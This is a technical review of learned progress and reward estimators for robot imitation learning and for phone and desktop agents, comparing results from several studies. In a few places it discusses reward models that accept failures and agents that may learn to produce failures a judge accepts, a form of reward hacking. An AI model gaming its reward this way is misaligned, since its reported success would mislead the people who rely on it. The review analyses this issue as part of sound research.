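Chen and colleagues conclude that the estimator's quality is central, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that weighting helps. Two equally good policies would differ by as much as 8 to 3 about 10% of the time, although SARM's lead in all four columns makes luck a less likely explanation.

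The two-minute filter helped with flat shirts, but it discarded nine tenths of the data. The discarded data may have included many of the recordings in which flattening was difficult, which a policy needs for crumpled shirts.

Weighting has also helped with folding shorts. A policy trained by imitation weighted with SARM2's scores folded 5 of 12 crumpled pairs, while one trained by plain imitation folded none.

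### Whole recordings or single moments

Filtering demonstrations by episode length discards the good steps in slow recordings and keeps the fumbled steps in fast ones. In a peg-insertion test from *Not All Actions Contribute Equally* (2026), removing whole low-quality recordings raised the success rate from 50% to 66.7%, while filtering individual steps raised it to 100%.

*WARP-RM* includes a larger comparison on crumpled T-shirts, with 20 trials per policy. The program discards every one-second chunk that ends at or below the average pace of the fastest demonstrations and weights the rest by their speed.

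| Longest demonstration allowed | Hours of data | Successes, plain imitation | Successes, weighted by speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| 90 seconds | 71 | 2 | 19 |
| 120 seconds | 140 | 0 | 14 |

Filtering by length can work very well if enough fast demonstrations remain. A policy trained by plain imitation on 36 hours of fast folding never failed, but adding slower demonstrations ruined its performance. Even with the fast set, weighting by progress scores cut the average folding time from 114 seconds to 64.

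The results seem to depend heavily on how much data the filter removes. On the 90-second set, discarding only chunks with zero or negative speed kept 97% of the data and led to 3 successes. Keeping the fastest 34% led to 19 successes, or 16 when the remaining chunks were weighted equally.

This may explain a poor result for SARM. When the researchers added annotated recordings to each set, the policy weighted by SARM succeeded 19 times with the 60-second set but only twice with the 90-second set. SARM kept 67% of the 90-second set. DemInf, which selects whole recordings, kept 34% of it, and the resulting policy succeeded 18 times. Several of SARM's developers also worked on this study, so unfamiliarity with the method is an unlikely cause.

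A test in simulation removed this difference by having every selection method keep 31.5% of the data. The robot had to put six bottles in a bin, and each policy attempted the same 512 scenes.

| Selection method | Bottles placed per scene |
|---|---|
| All data | 3.89 |
| Random selection | 3.77 |
| ReWiND | 3.78 |
| SARM, with exact stage boundaries | 4.19 |
| DemInf | 4.33 |
| WARP-RM | 4.53 |

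Selecting moments with WARP-RM was only about 5% better than selecting whole recordings. SARM did worse than whole-recording selection even with exact stage boundaries from the simulator. The quality of a filter's scores thus matters more than whether it selects moments or whole recordings.

Hugging Face's *Unfolding Robotics* (2026) describes an independent attempt to use SARM weights on 131 hours of shirt-folding demonstrations. The team treated the whole task as one stage, so the labels came from elapsed time. Each policy got ten trials with flat shirts and ten with crumpled ones. For one training recipe, overall success was 40% with the weights and 35% without them, a difference well within chance. Neither of these two policies folded a crumpled shirt.

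The same recipe reached 90% after further training on 1,200 carefully chosen and newly recorded episodes. The team concludes that data quality mattered most. But a policy trained on those episodes without the weights reached 40%, while one that started from the same policy and used the weights reached 75%. The second policy also output movements relative to the robot's current position, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the weights.

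### Advantage as an input

The policy π*0.6 trains on every recorded action, each labeled good or bad. The labels come from a value function that Amin and colleagues train to predict the number of steps until success, with a reward of −1 for each step.

To judge an action, the system looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second:

A = (rewards over 50 steps) + V(later) − V(now).

Suppose the value function predicts 1,000 remaining steps. If it predicts 950 one second (50 steps) later, the robot has moved at the expected pace, and the advantage is −50 − 950 + 1,000 = 0. If it predicts 920, the advantage is 30. If the robot drops the shirt and the prediction rises to 1,100, the advantage is −150.

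The advantage then becomes a text label in the policy's input, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative." The threshold usually gives about 40% of the robot's own attempts the positive label. For T-shirts and shorts, the share is about 10%, because imitating the demonstrations produced a reliable but slow policy. Human corrections always get the positive label. The policy learns to reproduce actions with either label, and during use it always receives the positive one.

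For example, suppose two grips are equally common in the data, but 60% of the uses of one grip and 20% of the uses of the other have a positive label. Among actions with the positive label, the better grip accounts for 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10), or 75%. A policy that always receives this label should therefore choose the better grip 75% of the time instead of 50%.

Training on a new task follows a cycle:

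1. The policy imitates demonstrations, all with the positive label.
2. The robot attempts the task. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
3. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task so far.
4. The policy trains on the same data with new labels, and the cycle returns to step 2.

Both networks restart from their original pretrained versions in each cycle, which Amin and colleagues found useful for preventing drift.

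For T-shirts and shorts, two cycles of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number of garments folded per hour by 50%. The success rate passed 90% after the first cycle, so the second mainly made the robot faster. For box assembly, output per hour fell after the first cycle but reached twice its starting level after the second. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except folding varied laundry, and one made espresso for 13 hours straight.

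In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, which the starting policy often got wrong. After two cycles of 600 attempts, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, this required no human corrections, but the appendix lists more than 600 corrected episodes for the same test.

Amin and colleagues prefer labels to weights because weighting discards or nearly ignores much of the data. Their policy folded far more T-shirts and shorts per hour than one trained with advantage-weighted regression on the same robot data. The weighted policy had a reasonable success rate but was slow. It started from a model pretrained without advantage labels, so the comparison does not isolate the choice between labels and weights. They also did not test a policy that simply imitated the successful attempts, which would show how much the value function adds.

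### Less room to exploit errors

Weighting limits the damage from a bad score because the score can only change how often the policy imitates recorded actions. If no weight exceeds 1 and the average weight is w̄, an action that makes up a share p of the data can't make up more than p/w̄ after weighting. Suppose 0.5% of the recorded actions lead to opening the wrong drawer, and the estimator gives them all a weight of 1. If the average weight is 0.5, their share rises only to 1%. By contrast, reinforcement learning more than tripled the rate of wrong-cube stacks in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

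The estimator's scores are also likely to be more accurate, since the demonstrations resemble the recordings it learned from. The policy never acts during training, so it can't find unfamiliar states with falsely high scores. It may still reach such states after training, because no policy imitates perfectly, but training doesn't reward it for reaching them.

Repeating the process weakens this protection. In π*0.6, the robot's own attempts are added to the data in every cycle. If an overrated behavior doubled its share of the data each time, it would grow from 0.5% to 8% in four cycles. The human success labels counteract this growth.

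The drawback of this safety is that the policy can't discover anything new. *WARP-RM* acknowledges that its policy is limited to behavior in the training data, and Chen and colleagues cite the same limitation as a reason for letting SARM2's policies practice.

### Useful actions that lose weight

A low weight can remove actions that the policy needs. Suppose a robot holding a peg at a bad angle backs away for two seconds, and its score falls by 0.02 each second. It then inserts the peg over the next two seconds, and the score rises by 0.10. With a one-second window, the backward movement has a weight of 0, so the policy learns to insert a well-aligned peg but not to back away from a badly aligned one.

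A four-second window would give the start of the detour a net gain of 0.06. *RynnValue* (2026) uses this kind of rule, keeping only frames that precede a net gain within a window. But a longer window also keeps real mistakes if the person quickly corrects them.

Pauses and slow, careful movements may also get low weights. π*0.6 uses a single threshold for the whole task to decide which actions are labeled positive. If every sensible action in some state is slow, such as when lining up a delicate part, none of them may get a positive label there. The policy then has to generalize from other states to produce a "positive" action in that one.

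*GR-RL* (2025) trains a robot to lace shoes. To separate mistakes from recoveries, people mark the frames where an operator has to try again. If the retries in a successful recording start at frames 100 and 220, the program adds two failed recordings, one ending at each of those frames. The learned score should then be lower for the actions that made a retry necessary than for the retry that worked.

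Existing tests provide more evidence about whether scores detect mistakes than about whether filters keep recoveries. In 23 of 24 annotated mistakes, WARP-RM predicted a lower speed than during productive work in the same episode. *WARP-RM* cautions that this doesn't show that the filter keeps useful recoveries. *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (2026) proposes a similar check for setbacks, which counts how often an estimator's score falls far enough across 100 hand-marked deviations in successful recordings.

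Consistent errors do more harm than random ones, which partly cancel out over many demonstrations. Suppose an estimator detects folds less reliably on black shirts, so the same movement scores 0.012 on a white shirt and 0.006 on a black one. With the shirt experiment's threshold and a mean and spread of 0.01 each, the weights are 1 and 0.4. The policy then learns much less from the black-shirt demonstrations, even though the folding was just as good. The training loss won't reveal the problem, because it gives those same demonstrations little weight.

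## A progress reward for phone agents

A phone agent's attempt at a task is a short list of separate actions, such as typing a search or tapping a button, so a program can compare two attempts action by action. Robot attempts are harder to compare this way because each is one continuous movement and no two recordings are identical. *PROGRM* (May 2025) uses comparisons between phone agents' attempts to label progress without annotators, trains an estimator on the labels, and uses the estimator's scores to reward an agent in the WikiHow app.

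### Scrolling takes time but may get nowhere

Elapsed fraction is a poor measure of progress on a phone because agents waste many steps. Zhang and colleagues asked several people to try the WikiHow tasks they had built, and most tasks needed only about five steps. Successful attempts in the training data for *PROGRM* average 14 steps. Some contain useless steps added on purpose, but agents also scroll, wait, open the wrong page and go back.

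Suppose an agent needs five actions to bookmark an article but also scrolls nine times. Time labels would credit the scrolling with 9/14 (64%) of the progress, and a reward based on them would teach the agent to scroll. Failed attempts can't have time labels.

Some tasks require scrolling. To rate a WikiHow article, for example, an agent has to scroll to the buttons at the bottom of the page. The labels therefore have to distinguish the scrolls a task requires from the ones it doesn't.

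### Recipes from successful attempts

The researchers assume that the actions shared by several successful attempts are the ones that matter. To find them, a program computes the *longest common subsequence*, the longest list of actions that appears in both attempts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For example, two agents might bookmark the same article like this:

- *Attempt A:* type the title, tap the article, scroll down, scroll up, tap the bookmark button, open the menu, tap "Bookmarks."
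- *Attempt B:* type the title, go back, type the title again, tap the article, tap the bookmark button, open the menu, tap "Bookmarks."

Five actions remain: type the title, tap the article, tap the bookmark button, open the menu and tap "Bookmarks." The last two are part of the task because the agent has to check its bookmarks after adding one, according to the benchmark's documentation, *WikiHow Task Set*. The researchers call such a list a *recipe*.

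Two agents may type different words for the same search, so the program allows partial matches. Let S(i, j) be the best matching score for the first i actions of one attempt and the first j actions of the other. The program fills in a table of these scores with the rule

S(i, j) = max{S(i−1, j−1) + f(aᵢ, bⱼ), S(i−1, j), S(i, j−1)}.

The match score f is 0 for actions of different types. For two pieces of typed text, f is their similarity in meaning, as measured by a small language model. Two waiting steps score 0.4, because waiting is sometimes necessary but usually not. Any other pair scores 1 if the actions are identical and 0 otherwise.

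The whole procedure has four steps:

1. *Group the successes.* The program divides the matching score of two attempts by the length of the shorter one. Attempts go in the same group only if every pair scores above 0.6. Attempts A and B score 5/7, or 0.71, so they belong together. A very different route to the same goal gets its own group.
2. *Extract a recipe from each group.* With three or more attempts, the program compares the first two, then compares the result with the third, and so on. This is an approximation, but an exact comparison of many lists takes too long.
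3. *Match every attempt to a recipe.* The program chooses the recipe of which the attempt completes the largest share. Failed attempts go through this step too.
4. *Label the steps.* An action that matches position κ of a recipe with L actions gets the label κ/L. Any other action keeps the label of the last match before it.

The table applies the five-action recipe to a failed attempt. The reward is the difference between consecutive labels, starting from 0.

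| Step | Action | Position in recipe | Label | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Type the title | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Tap the article | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Scroll down | None | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Scroll down | None | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 | Scroll up | None | 0.4 | 0 |
| 6 | Tap the bookmark button | 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 7 | Scroll down | None | 0.6 | 0 |

The agent never opened its list of bookmarks, so an outcome reward would be 0 for all seven steps. The recipe gives credit for the three useful actions but not for the scrolling.

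The label depends on the position of the latest match, not on the number of matches. This helps when an agent finds a shortcut, since it can skip an unnecessary action and still end at 1. But an agent that skips a necessary action can also end at 1. Suppose an agent opens the article and then checks its bookmarks without having added any. Its actions match positions 1, 2, 4 and 5, so by the formula its last label is 1, even though the task failed.

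Recipes also depend on having several successful attempts to compare. If a task has only one, the recipe is that entire attempt, including any wrong turns, and its labels equal the fraction of the attempt elapsed.

### Training the estimator and the agent

The estimator is Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, with a small network added to produce a score between 0 and 1. It receives the instruction, all past actions and the current screen, given as a text list of buttons and other elements. It does not receive earlier screens because they would make the input too long.

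Training minimizes the binary cross-entropy between the label p* and the score p̂:

−p* log p̂ − (1 − p*) log(1 − p̂).

This loss is lowest when the score equals the label. For a label of 0.4, the loss is 0.67 at a score of 0.4 and 1.05 at a score of 0.8.

The researchers collected 7,725 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o-mini, then added synthetic ones to reach 10,438, of which 5,729 succeed and 4,709 fail. They made synthetic failures by pairing attempts with instructions for other tasks or letting an agent act at random. They made synthetic successes by taking real ones and adding or removing actions with no lasting effect, such as scrolling down and back up. The labels need no annotators, but when the agents had never solved a task, the researchers wrote out a successful attempt by hand.

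Failed attempts are longer than successful ones, so the researchers used only 63% of the steps from failures, which made the number of steps from each about equal. The estimator's final training set has 113,270 steps.

They trained a second version of the estimator without recipes. Its key steps are the ones that trigger the benchmark's handwritten checks for completed parts of a task, and progress rises by the same amount at each one. In a task with three key steps, the labels at those steps are 0.33, 0.67 and 1.

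The agent is another copy of Qwen2.5-7B. It first imitated 10,000 steps from successful attempts, then practiced in the app with the estimator's progress differences as rewards. The learning method, REINFORCE++, doesn't need a separate value function. Each action gets credit for later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. In the example, tapping the article gets an extra 0.13 for the bookmark four steps later, compared with 0.18 if the agent had bookmarked the article immediately. Useless scrolling gets no reward and reduces the credit for the useful actions before it.

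### One more task in 150

The main comparison is with an *outcome reward model*, a network trained on the same attempts to predict only success or failure. The researchers also tested GUI-R1, which needs no reward model because it rewards an agent for choosing the same action as in a recorded successful attempt. The benchmark has 59 tasks that involve moving between pages, 51 that require an action inside an article, and 40 that require answering a question about an article. The table shows the number of tasks each agent completed, calculated from the published percentages.

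| Agent | Between pages (of 59) | Inside an article (of 51) | Questions (of 40) | Total (of 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 42 | 24 | 12 | 78 (52.00%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46 | 30 | 8 | 84 (56.00%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 32 | 8 | 7 | 47 (31.33%) |
| Imitation only | 37 | 43 | 4 | 84 (56.00%) |
| GUI-R1 | 37 | 44 | 6 | 87 (58.00%) |
| Outcome reward model | 43 | 40 | 5 | 88 (58.67%) |
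| Progress, recipe labels | 41 | 42 | 6 | 89 (59.33%) |
| Progress, milestone labels | 43 | 45 | 5 | 93 (62.00%) |

Most of the improvement came from imitation, which raised the total from 47 to 84 tasks out of 150. Practice with the outcome reward model added four more, and practice with recipe labels added five. That one-task difference is far too small to show that recipe labels work better. GUI-R1 was only two tasks behind the recipe version.

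Milestone labels did better, with five more completed tasks than the outcome reward model. Even this difference could easily be due to chance. If the results were independent, two equally good agents would differ by at least five tasks about 60% of the time. The true figure is probably somewhat lower because both agents attempted the same tasks.

The best result, 67.33% (101 tasks), came from training an agent with milestone labels for about 30,000 steps instead of 20,000. This shows that the agent was still improving at 20,000 steps. The researchers didn't train with any other reward for that long, so it's unclear whether the agent's lead over the one trained with the outcome reward model would have grown.

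The milestone version also depends on the handwritten checks that a learned estimator is supposed to replace. The researchers don't report training an agent directly on the rewards from those checks, which would show how much performance the agent loses by training on the estimator's predictions instead.

The researchers tested a longer reward window, which rewards each step for the change in progress over the last three steps instead of one. The success rate fell from 62% to 54%, below that of imitation alone. They conclude that longer windows suit tasks with very long attempts or very small actions, not ordinary phone tasks.

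The bookmarking example suggests why. With a three-step window, the rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.2. The first scroll now gets as much reward as opening the article, and the last one gets as much as adding the bookmark. The wider window gives useless actions credit for the useful ones just before them.

### Better judgments, similar agents

The estimators improved much more than the agents did. The researchers compared each reward model's judgments of success with the benchmark's own checks.

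| Reward model | Successes recognized | Failures recognized | Failures judged as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model | 81 of 88 | 29 of 62 | 33 |
| Progress, recipe labels | 86 of 89 | 50 of 61 | 11 |
| Progress, milestone labels | 86 of 93 | 55 of 57 | 2 |

The outcome reward model accepted more than half of the failures as successes. The share fell to 18% with recipe labels and to 4% with milestone labels.

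The success counts, 88, 89 and 93, match the totals of the three trained agents, so each model seems to have scored the agent it had trained. This makes the comparison less direct, because the models scored different attempts. The outcome reward model may have been worse from the start, or its agent may have learned to produce failures that the model accepts. But testing each model on its own agent is also more demanding than testing it on old recordings, because the attempts include the behavior that its reward encouraged.

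Recipe labels raised the accuracy of these judgments from 73% to 91%, but surprisingly, the agent completed only one more task. It may have practiced too little for the better reward to matter. An agent may also learn most of what it needs from a reward model that accepts near misses.

In another test, the researchers measured the average error of the scores at key steps, treating the milestone labels as correct. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they prompted to write a percentage.

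| Model | Average error | Time per score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no reasoning | 0.638 | 5.7 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 0.177 | 8.5 seconds |
| Outcome reward model | 0.171 | 0.05 seconds |
| Progress, recipe labels | 0.126 | 0.05 seconds |
| Progress, milestone labels | 0.036 | 0.05 seconds |

The milestone version has an advantage because it learned from the same kind of label. The recipe version's error is a fairer measure of how well the method works without handwritten checks. It is lower than the outcome reward model's, but not by much. For comparison, always answering 0.67 on a task with three milestones would give an average error of 0.22.

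The test also leaves out the steps between milestones, where a good estimator has to keep its score flat. There is indirect evidence that the estimators do this. The researchers counted how often agents got stuck repeating useless actions, and this failure fell most in the agents trained with progress rewards, as one would expect if another useless scroll brought no reward.

The estimator can detect lost progress, although its training labels never decrease during an attempt. In one successful attempt, the agent searched for an article, and the score fell when it pressed the back button and rose again when it recovered. The score probably fell because the estimator sees the current screen, and after the agent went back, that screen looked like one from earlier in the task.

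### Thumbs down instead of thumbs up

On tasks inside an article, practice with the outcome reward model lowered successes from 43 to 40, and practice with recipe labels lowered them to 42. Among the new failures, the researchers found agents doing almost the right thing. For example, one agent gave an article a thumbs-down when the instruction asked for a thumbs-up. Both reward models sometimes gave such attempts a high score. As with the robot that opened the wrong drawer, the models detected the kind of action but not whether it was the one requested.

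The way recipes assign labels may contribute to this error. Suppose a successful rating takes nine actions: typing the title, tapping the article, scrolling six times and tapping thumbs-up. An agent that gets the first eight right but then taps thumbs-down has a label of 8/9, or 0.89. The benchmark divides the same task into searching, opening the article and rating it, so the milestone label is 0.67. An estimator can more easily mistake an attempt labeled 0.89 for a success than one labeled 0.67. The correct final tap is also worth 0.11 with the recipe but 0.33 with milestones, so the recipe gives the agent a weaker incentive to get it right.

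The synthetic failures probably don't help much either, because most of them look obviously different from a success, like the mismatched videos in Robometer's training data. But a thumbs-down attempt differs from a success in only one action out of nine.

A wrong rating is worse than none, but only 16 of the 150 test tasks involve rating an article (10 with a thumbs-up and 6 with a thumbs-down), so the effect on the overall success rate is small.

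### One app and 2025 baselines

All of these results come from one app, WikiHow, which the researchers chose because its milestones let them check the recipes. They acknowledge that the estimator may not work as well elsewhere. WikiHow articles share a layout, and most tasks start with the same search. In an app with many ways to reach a goal, successful attempts may have few actions in common.

The need for earlier successes is a more basic limitation. A progress reward is most useful for tasks that an agent rarely completes, but those tasks also have the fewest successful attempts to build a recipe from. The trained estimator can score a task that has no recipe, but it still needs successes on tasks similar enough to learn from.

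A recipe can also undervalue a new route. Hao, Hao and colleagues (*StainFlow*, 2026) object that methods like this one may tie a task with several solutions to one particular definition of progress. Separate recipes for separate groups of attempts reduce this problem, but only for routes that some earlier attempt has taken. Zheng, Mo and colleagues (*Adaptive Milestone Reward for GUI Agents*, 2026) instead update their milestones when the agent finds a better route during training.

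The comparison with proprietary models is out of date. On AndroidWorld, a different benchmark with 116 tasks in Android apps, Zheng and colleagues list success rates of 34.5% for GPT-4o and 41.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) gives 80.2% for Gemini 3.1, and an agent described in *Coati* (2026) averages 86.5%. These figures don't translate directly to WikiHow, but outperforming Claude 3.7 Sonnet there is no longer a sign of a strong agent. A more capable agent would also leave fewer useful steps in failed attempts for a progress reward to recover.

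## From robot video to screen recordings

Many GUI agents work from screenshots alone, whereas the *PROGRM* estimator reads the screen as text. A sequence of screenshots is a kind of video, so the methods that learn a robot's progress from the order and timing of video frames might also work on recordings of people using computers.

### Progress in a dungeon game

Bruce, Anand and colleagues (2023), in *Learning About Progress From Experts*, tried something similar with recordings of people playing NetHack, a turn-based game about exploring a dungeon drawn with text characters. A full game can take an experienced player 24 hours and more than 30,000 actions, and the game's score is a poor guide to how close the player is to winning. The recordings show the screen but not the players' actions.

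A network receives two screens from the same game, i and j, and predicts how many steps separate them. The gap can be one step or many thousands, so the target uses a logarithmic scale:

y = sign(j − i) × log(1 + |j − i|).

The target is 2.2 for a gap of 8 steps and 9.0 for a gap of 8,000. As in TimeRewarder, pairs in reverse order have negative targets, and nobody has to label progress.

The network stays frozen during reinforcement learning. It compares the current screen with the one from eight steps earlier, and the agent receives 0.01 times the predicted distance on top of the task's own reward. In one task, the agent earns 1,000 points for finding a character called the Oracle, which takes the trained agent about 550 steps on average. At the human players' pace, the progress reward would total about 44 points over those steps, far less than the reward for reaching the goal.

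The agent outperformed the best earlier methods on hard NetHack tasks, including four on which the competing methods earned no reward. Measuring progress over a few steps worked much better than measuring it from the start of the game. Eight steps are about 1.5% of the way to the Oracle, whereas the three-step window that hurt the *PROGRM* agent covers about a fifth of a typical successful phone attempt. A follow-up paper, *Accelerating Exploration and Representation Learning with Offline Pre-Training* (Mazoure, Bruce and Precup, 2023), found that agents needed less practice to learn when they combined a learned reward with a representation of the game pretrained on human play.

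Bruce and colleagues removed NetHack's timer from the screen because a network could use it to predict time gaps without learning anything about progress. Most desktops display a clock, which would allow the same shortcut. NetHack is also simpler because the network doesn't need an instruction, whereas a desktop estimator would have to score the same screen differently for "delete this folder" and "back up this folder."

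### What changes on a desktop

Robot video changes gradually, since an arm takes many frames to cross a table. VIP relies on this when it learns to place each frame slightly farther from the goal than the next. On a desktop, opening a file can replace the whole screen, while the click that completes a task may change only a checkbox. Small changes are a particular problem for VLAC's training rule, which sets progress to 0 when two images differ in less than 1% of their pixels. On a 1,920-by-1,080 screen, 1% is about 20,700 pixels, but a 16-by-16-pixel checkbox has only 256, so the rule would train the estimator to count ticking it as no progress. Sudden large changes may be less of a problem, since taking a staircase in NetHack also replaces the whole map.

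A camera can usually show whether a mug is on a shelf, but a screenshot may not show whether an agent has saved a file. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a benchmark by the Youtu-Agent Team for models that judge computer-using agents, includes a task to compress an image to under 600 KB in the image editor GIMP. The agent succeeded, but the screenshot didn't show the file size, so the judge had no evidence of success. More frames can't help if the information never appears on the screen. A short program could check the file directly, and *CUARewardBench* suggests combining such checks with learned judges.

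Rewinding also works less well on screen recordings. A reversed robot video often shows a plausible setback, but on a computer, going back is often the correct next step. For example, to turn off a browser's pop-up blocker, an agent opens the settings, flips a switch and returns to the original page. The return looks much like a reversed recording of opening the settings, which would be labeled as falling progress. An estimator trained on such recordings might therefore lower its score just as the agent finishes. The estimator needs a memory of what happened in between, as it does for the robot that returns each block to its place.

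Labeling progress by elapsed time can give most of the credit to waiting. Suppose a person chooses the settings for a video export with five clicks in 10 seconds, then waits 90 seconds for the computer to finish. Time labels assign 10% of the progress to the clicks and 90% to the wait, and a faster computer would change both shares. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps one screenshot per action instead. If the wait counts as one action, the clicks are five of the six actions and account for 83% of the progress. But useless scrolls would still earn credit, as they do with time labels on a phone. Effects can also appear late, as *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out, so a screenshot taken before a page loads makes a correct click look useless.

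Finally, software often offers many routes to the same result. An agent can rename a file through a menu, with a keyboard shortcut or by typing a command. RARM compares a robot's behavior with one demonstration. If that demonstration used the menu, RARM would probably not reward the typed command, because a command window looks nothing like a file manager. The NetHack result is encouraging because the network learned a useful reward even though the game generates a new dungeon each time. But the network learned from many recordings of a single game, and a desktop estimator may need similarly varied recordings for every application.

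### A judge for whole recordings

ExeVRM (Song and colleagues, March 2026) takes an instruction and a recording and predicts whether the agent succeeded. It doesn't output a completion percentage, so it could supply an outcome reward but not a progress score.

Its training set has 53,000 examples. About 23,000 are human demonstrations on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, and 7,000 come from a collection that also includes Android. The other 23,000 are attempts by 30 agents at tasks from OSWorld, a desktop benchmark, and 32% of these attempts succeeded.

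The first two sources contain mostly successes, so the researchers created failures by changing the instructions. GPT-5.2 receives part of a recording and writes an instruction that makes sense in the same windows but doesn't match what happens. It also identifies the step where the mismatch first becomes clear. For instance, if the recording shows someone making a heading bold, the new instruction could be to make it italic, and the mismatch would first become clear at the click on the bold button. These mismatched pairs of recordings and instructions are harder than Robometer's and resemble the same-scene examples that Luo and colleagues recommend.

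Long recordings at a readable resolution use too much memory, so ExeVRM discards parts of the images. Within a screenshot, it removes large, nearly uniform areas, such as an empty background. Across screenshots, it compares each small patch with the last version it kept from the same position, and drops the new one if their similarity is above 0.9999 out of 1. With a lower threshold, it could discard a small text edit that determines whether the task succeeded.

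This allowed the researchers to double the image height from 360 to 720 pixels, which raised accuracy from 81.5% to 84.7%. In a smaller version of the model, removing only unchanged patches gave 80.3% accuracy, compared with 77.6% for removing only uniform areas. The researchers suspect that uniform areas sometimes contain important details.

The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on 789 test recordings.

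| Recordings | ExeVRM | Seed-2.0 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu, by agents | 82.5 | 85.1 | 82.5 |
| Ubuntu, by people | 84.0 | 77.2 | 74.0 |
| macOS and Windows | 89.0 | 81.0 | 74.5 |
| Android | 83.5 | 78.0 | 74.5 |
| All | 84.7 | 80.3 | 75.0 |

ExeVRM's lead comes from the last three groups of recordings. The failures in those groups are mostly successful recordings paired with the wrong instruction, the kind of failure ExeVRM trained on. On agents' own attempts, it did slightly worse than ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro. The gap is only about five recordings, all from the same ten tasks, but the result provides no evidence that ExeVRM is better at recognizing agents' real mistakes.

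Song and colleagues also conclude that video works much better than a few screenshots, but they trained ExeVRM for this job and compared it with screenshot-based judges that had no such training. The published precision and recall imply that about 75% of the macOS and Windows recordings were successes when they tested the screenshot-based judges, but 50% when they tested ExeVRM. The two tests therefore seem to have used different recordings or labels.

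ExeVRM can also locate the first error in a failed attempt. Accuracy here is the overlap between the predicted and true time ranges, divided by the total time they cover. If the error lasts from second 10 to second 14 and the model predicts 12 to 16, the score is 2/6, or 0.33. ExeVRM scored higher than every other model in the comparison. A training rule could use the location to avoid penalizing useful steps before the error, but the location doesn't show whether the agent later recovered. The main experiments test ExeVRM only as a judge and don't use it to train an agent.

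### Scoring one action at a time

Most step-by-step rewards for screen agents measure whether an action was correct rather than how much of the task is done. Suppose an agent has to export a spreadsheet as a PDF. Opening the File menu is a correct step, and a progress estimator might raise its score from 0.2 to 0.4. If the agent then closes the menu and reopens it, the score falls and rises by the same amount, so rewards based on changes in progress add up to zero for those two steps. A judge that scores each step's correctness has to detect the repetition to avoid rewarding the agent again for opening the menu.

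*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) scores each step after an attempt is over. A model uses the agent's written explanations to divide the attempt into groups of steps with the same subgoal. It rates each action on whether the action worked and helped the subgoal, and each group on how much the group helped the whole task. The reward for an action is its own rating multiplied by its group's rating. For example, a useful action rated 0.8 in a group rated 0.4 receives 0.32, and a redundant action never receives more than 0.2. Because the groups are based on what the agent did, an unexpected route can still earn credit.

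StainFlow, by Hao and colleagues, comes closer to measuring progress. It identifies items that matter for the task, such as a contact or a file, and tracks how recently each was visible. If a model is 90% confident that a file is on the screen, the file's score is 0.90. For most items, the score halves with each step after the item disappears, so a score of 0.90 falls to about 0.23 after two steps. The average of these scores makes up 40% of the reward. The other 60% depends on whether a model confirms that the step changed something relevant. The evidence for such a change often spans more than ten steps.

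But an agent can have the right file on screen without having finished the work on it. When the researchers used only the visibility scores, failed attempts received an average reward of 0.62, compared with 0.41 under the full method.

In *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a VLM judges proposed actions before the agent carries them out. The agent first explores live websites. It then proposes several actions for each page it reached, and the VLM marks each one as helpful or not. This saves a lot of waiting for websites, but the VLM has to predict each action's effect. ClawGUI instead uses the screenshots from before and after an action, along with the list of earlier actions, to judge whether the action contributed to the task.

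PRO-CUA and ClawGUI therefore both estimate step correctness, and none of the four methods estimates value. The table compares each method's gains from training. The comparison reward depends only on success, except in PRO-CUA, where it depends on matching an action from a successful attempt.

| Method | Test | Before training | Comparison reward | Step scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | Three OSWorld applications | 22.6% | 30.4% | 34.5% |
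| StainFlow | AndroidWorld | 48.3% | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| PRO-CUA, smaller model | WebVoyager | 27.5% | 34.7% | 42.4% |
| ClawGUI | MobileWorld, 117 phone tasks | 11.1% | 14.5% | 17.1% |

Step scores probably help, since all four results favor them, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. ClawGUI's gain over the comparison reward is three tasks, and Tang and colleagues changed the learning algorithm along with the reward. StainFlow's gain is about nine tasks out of 116, a difference that two equally good agents would show about a quarter of the time if their results were independent. Shang and colleagues' agent averaged 34.5% over three runs, compared with 31.4% for one trained with SeekJudge, another step-scoring method.

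Most of PRO-CUA's gain seems to come from using more data. When He and colleagues used only pages from successful attempts, training to match recorded actions gave 34.7%, and training with two different VLM judges gave 36.6% and 36.8%. The full method also learns from failed attempts, which contain no trustworthy actions to match. On another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the smaller model scored 28.8% with PRO-CUA and 29.9% with matching.

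### How often the judges are right

*CUARewardBench* defines a good step as one that raises the chance of success and a bad step as one that lowers it. Like QVal's, this definition is based on value, but the people labeling the steps didn't specify which policy would take the remaining steps. They labeled 182 good actions and 164 bad ones, favoring good actions that weren't obvious and bad ones that looked reasonable. They largely left out redundant actions, so the benchmark doesn't show whether a judge would reward useless scrolling.

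The best single model in the original tests was GLM-4.5V. Shang and colleagues later compared it with GPT-5 and their own method.

| Judge | Good actions accepted | Bad actions rejected | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | 89.0% | 44.5% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5, lenient prompt | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5, strict prompt | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |
| Shang and colleagues | 87.8% | 73.9% | 81.3% |

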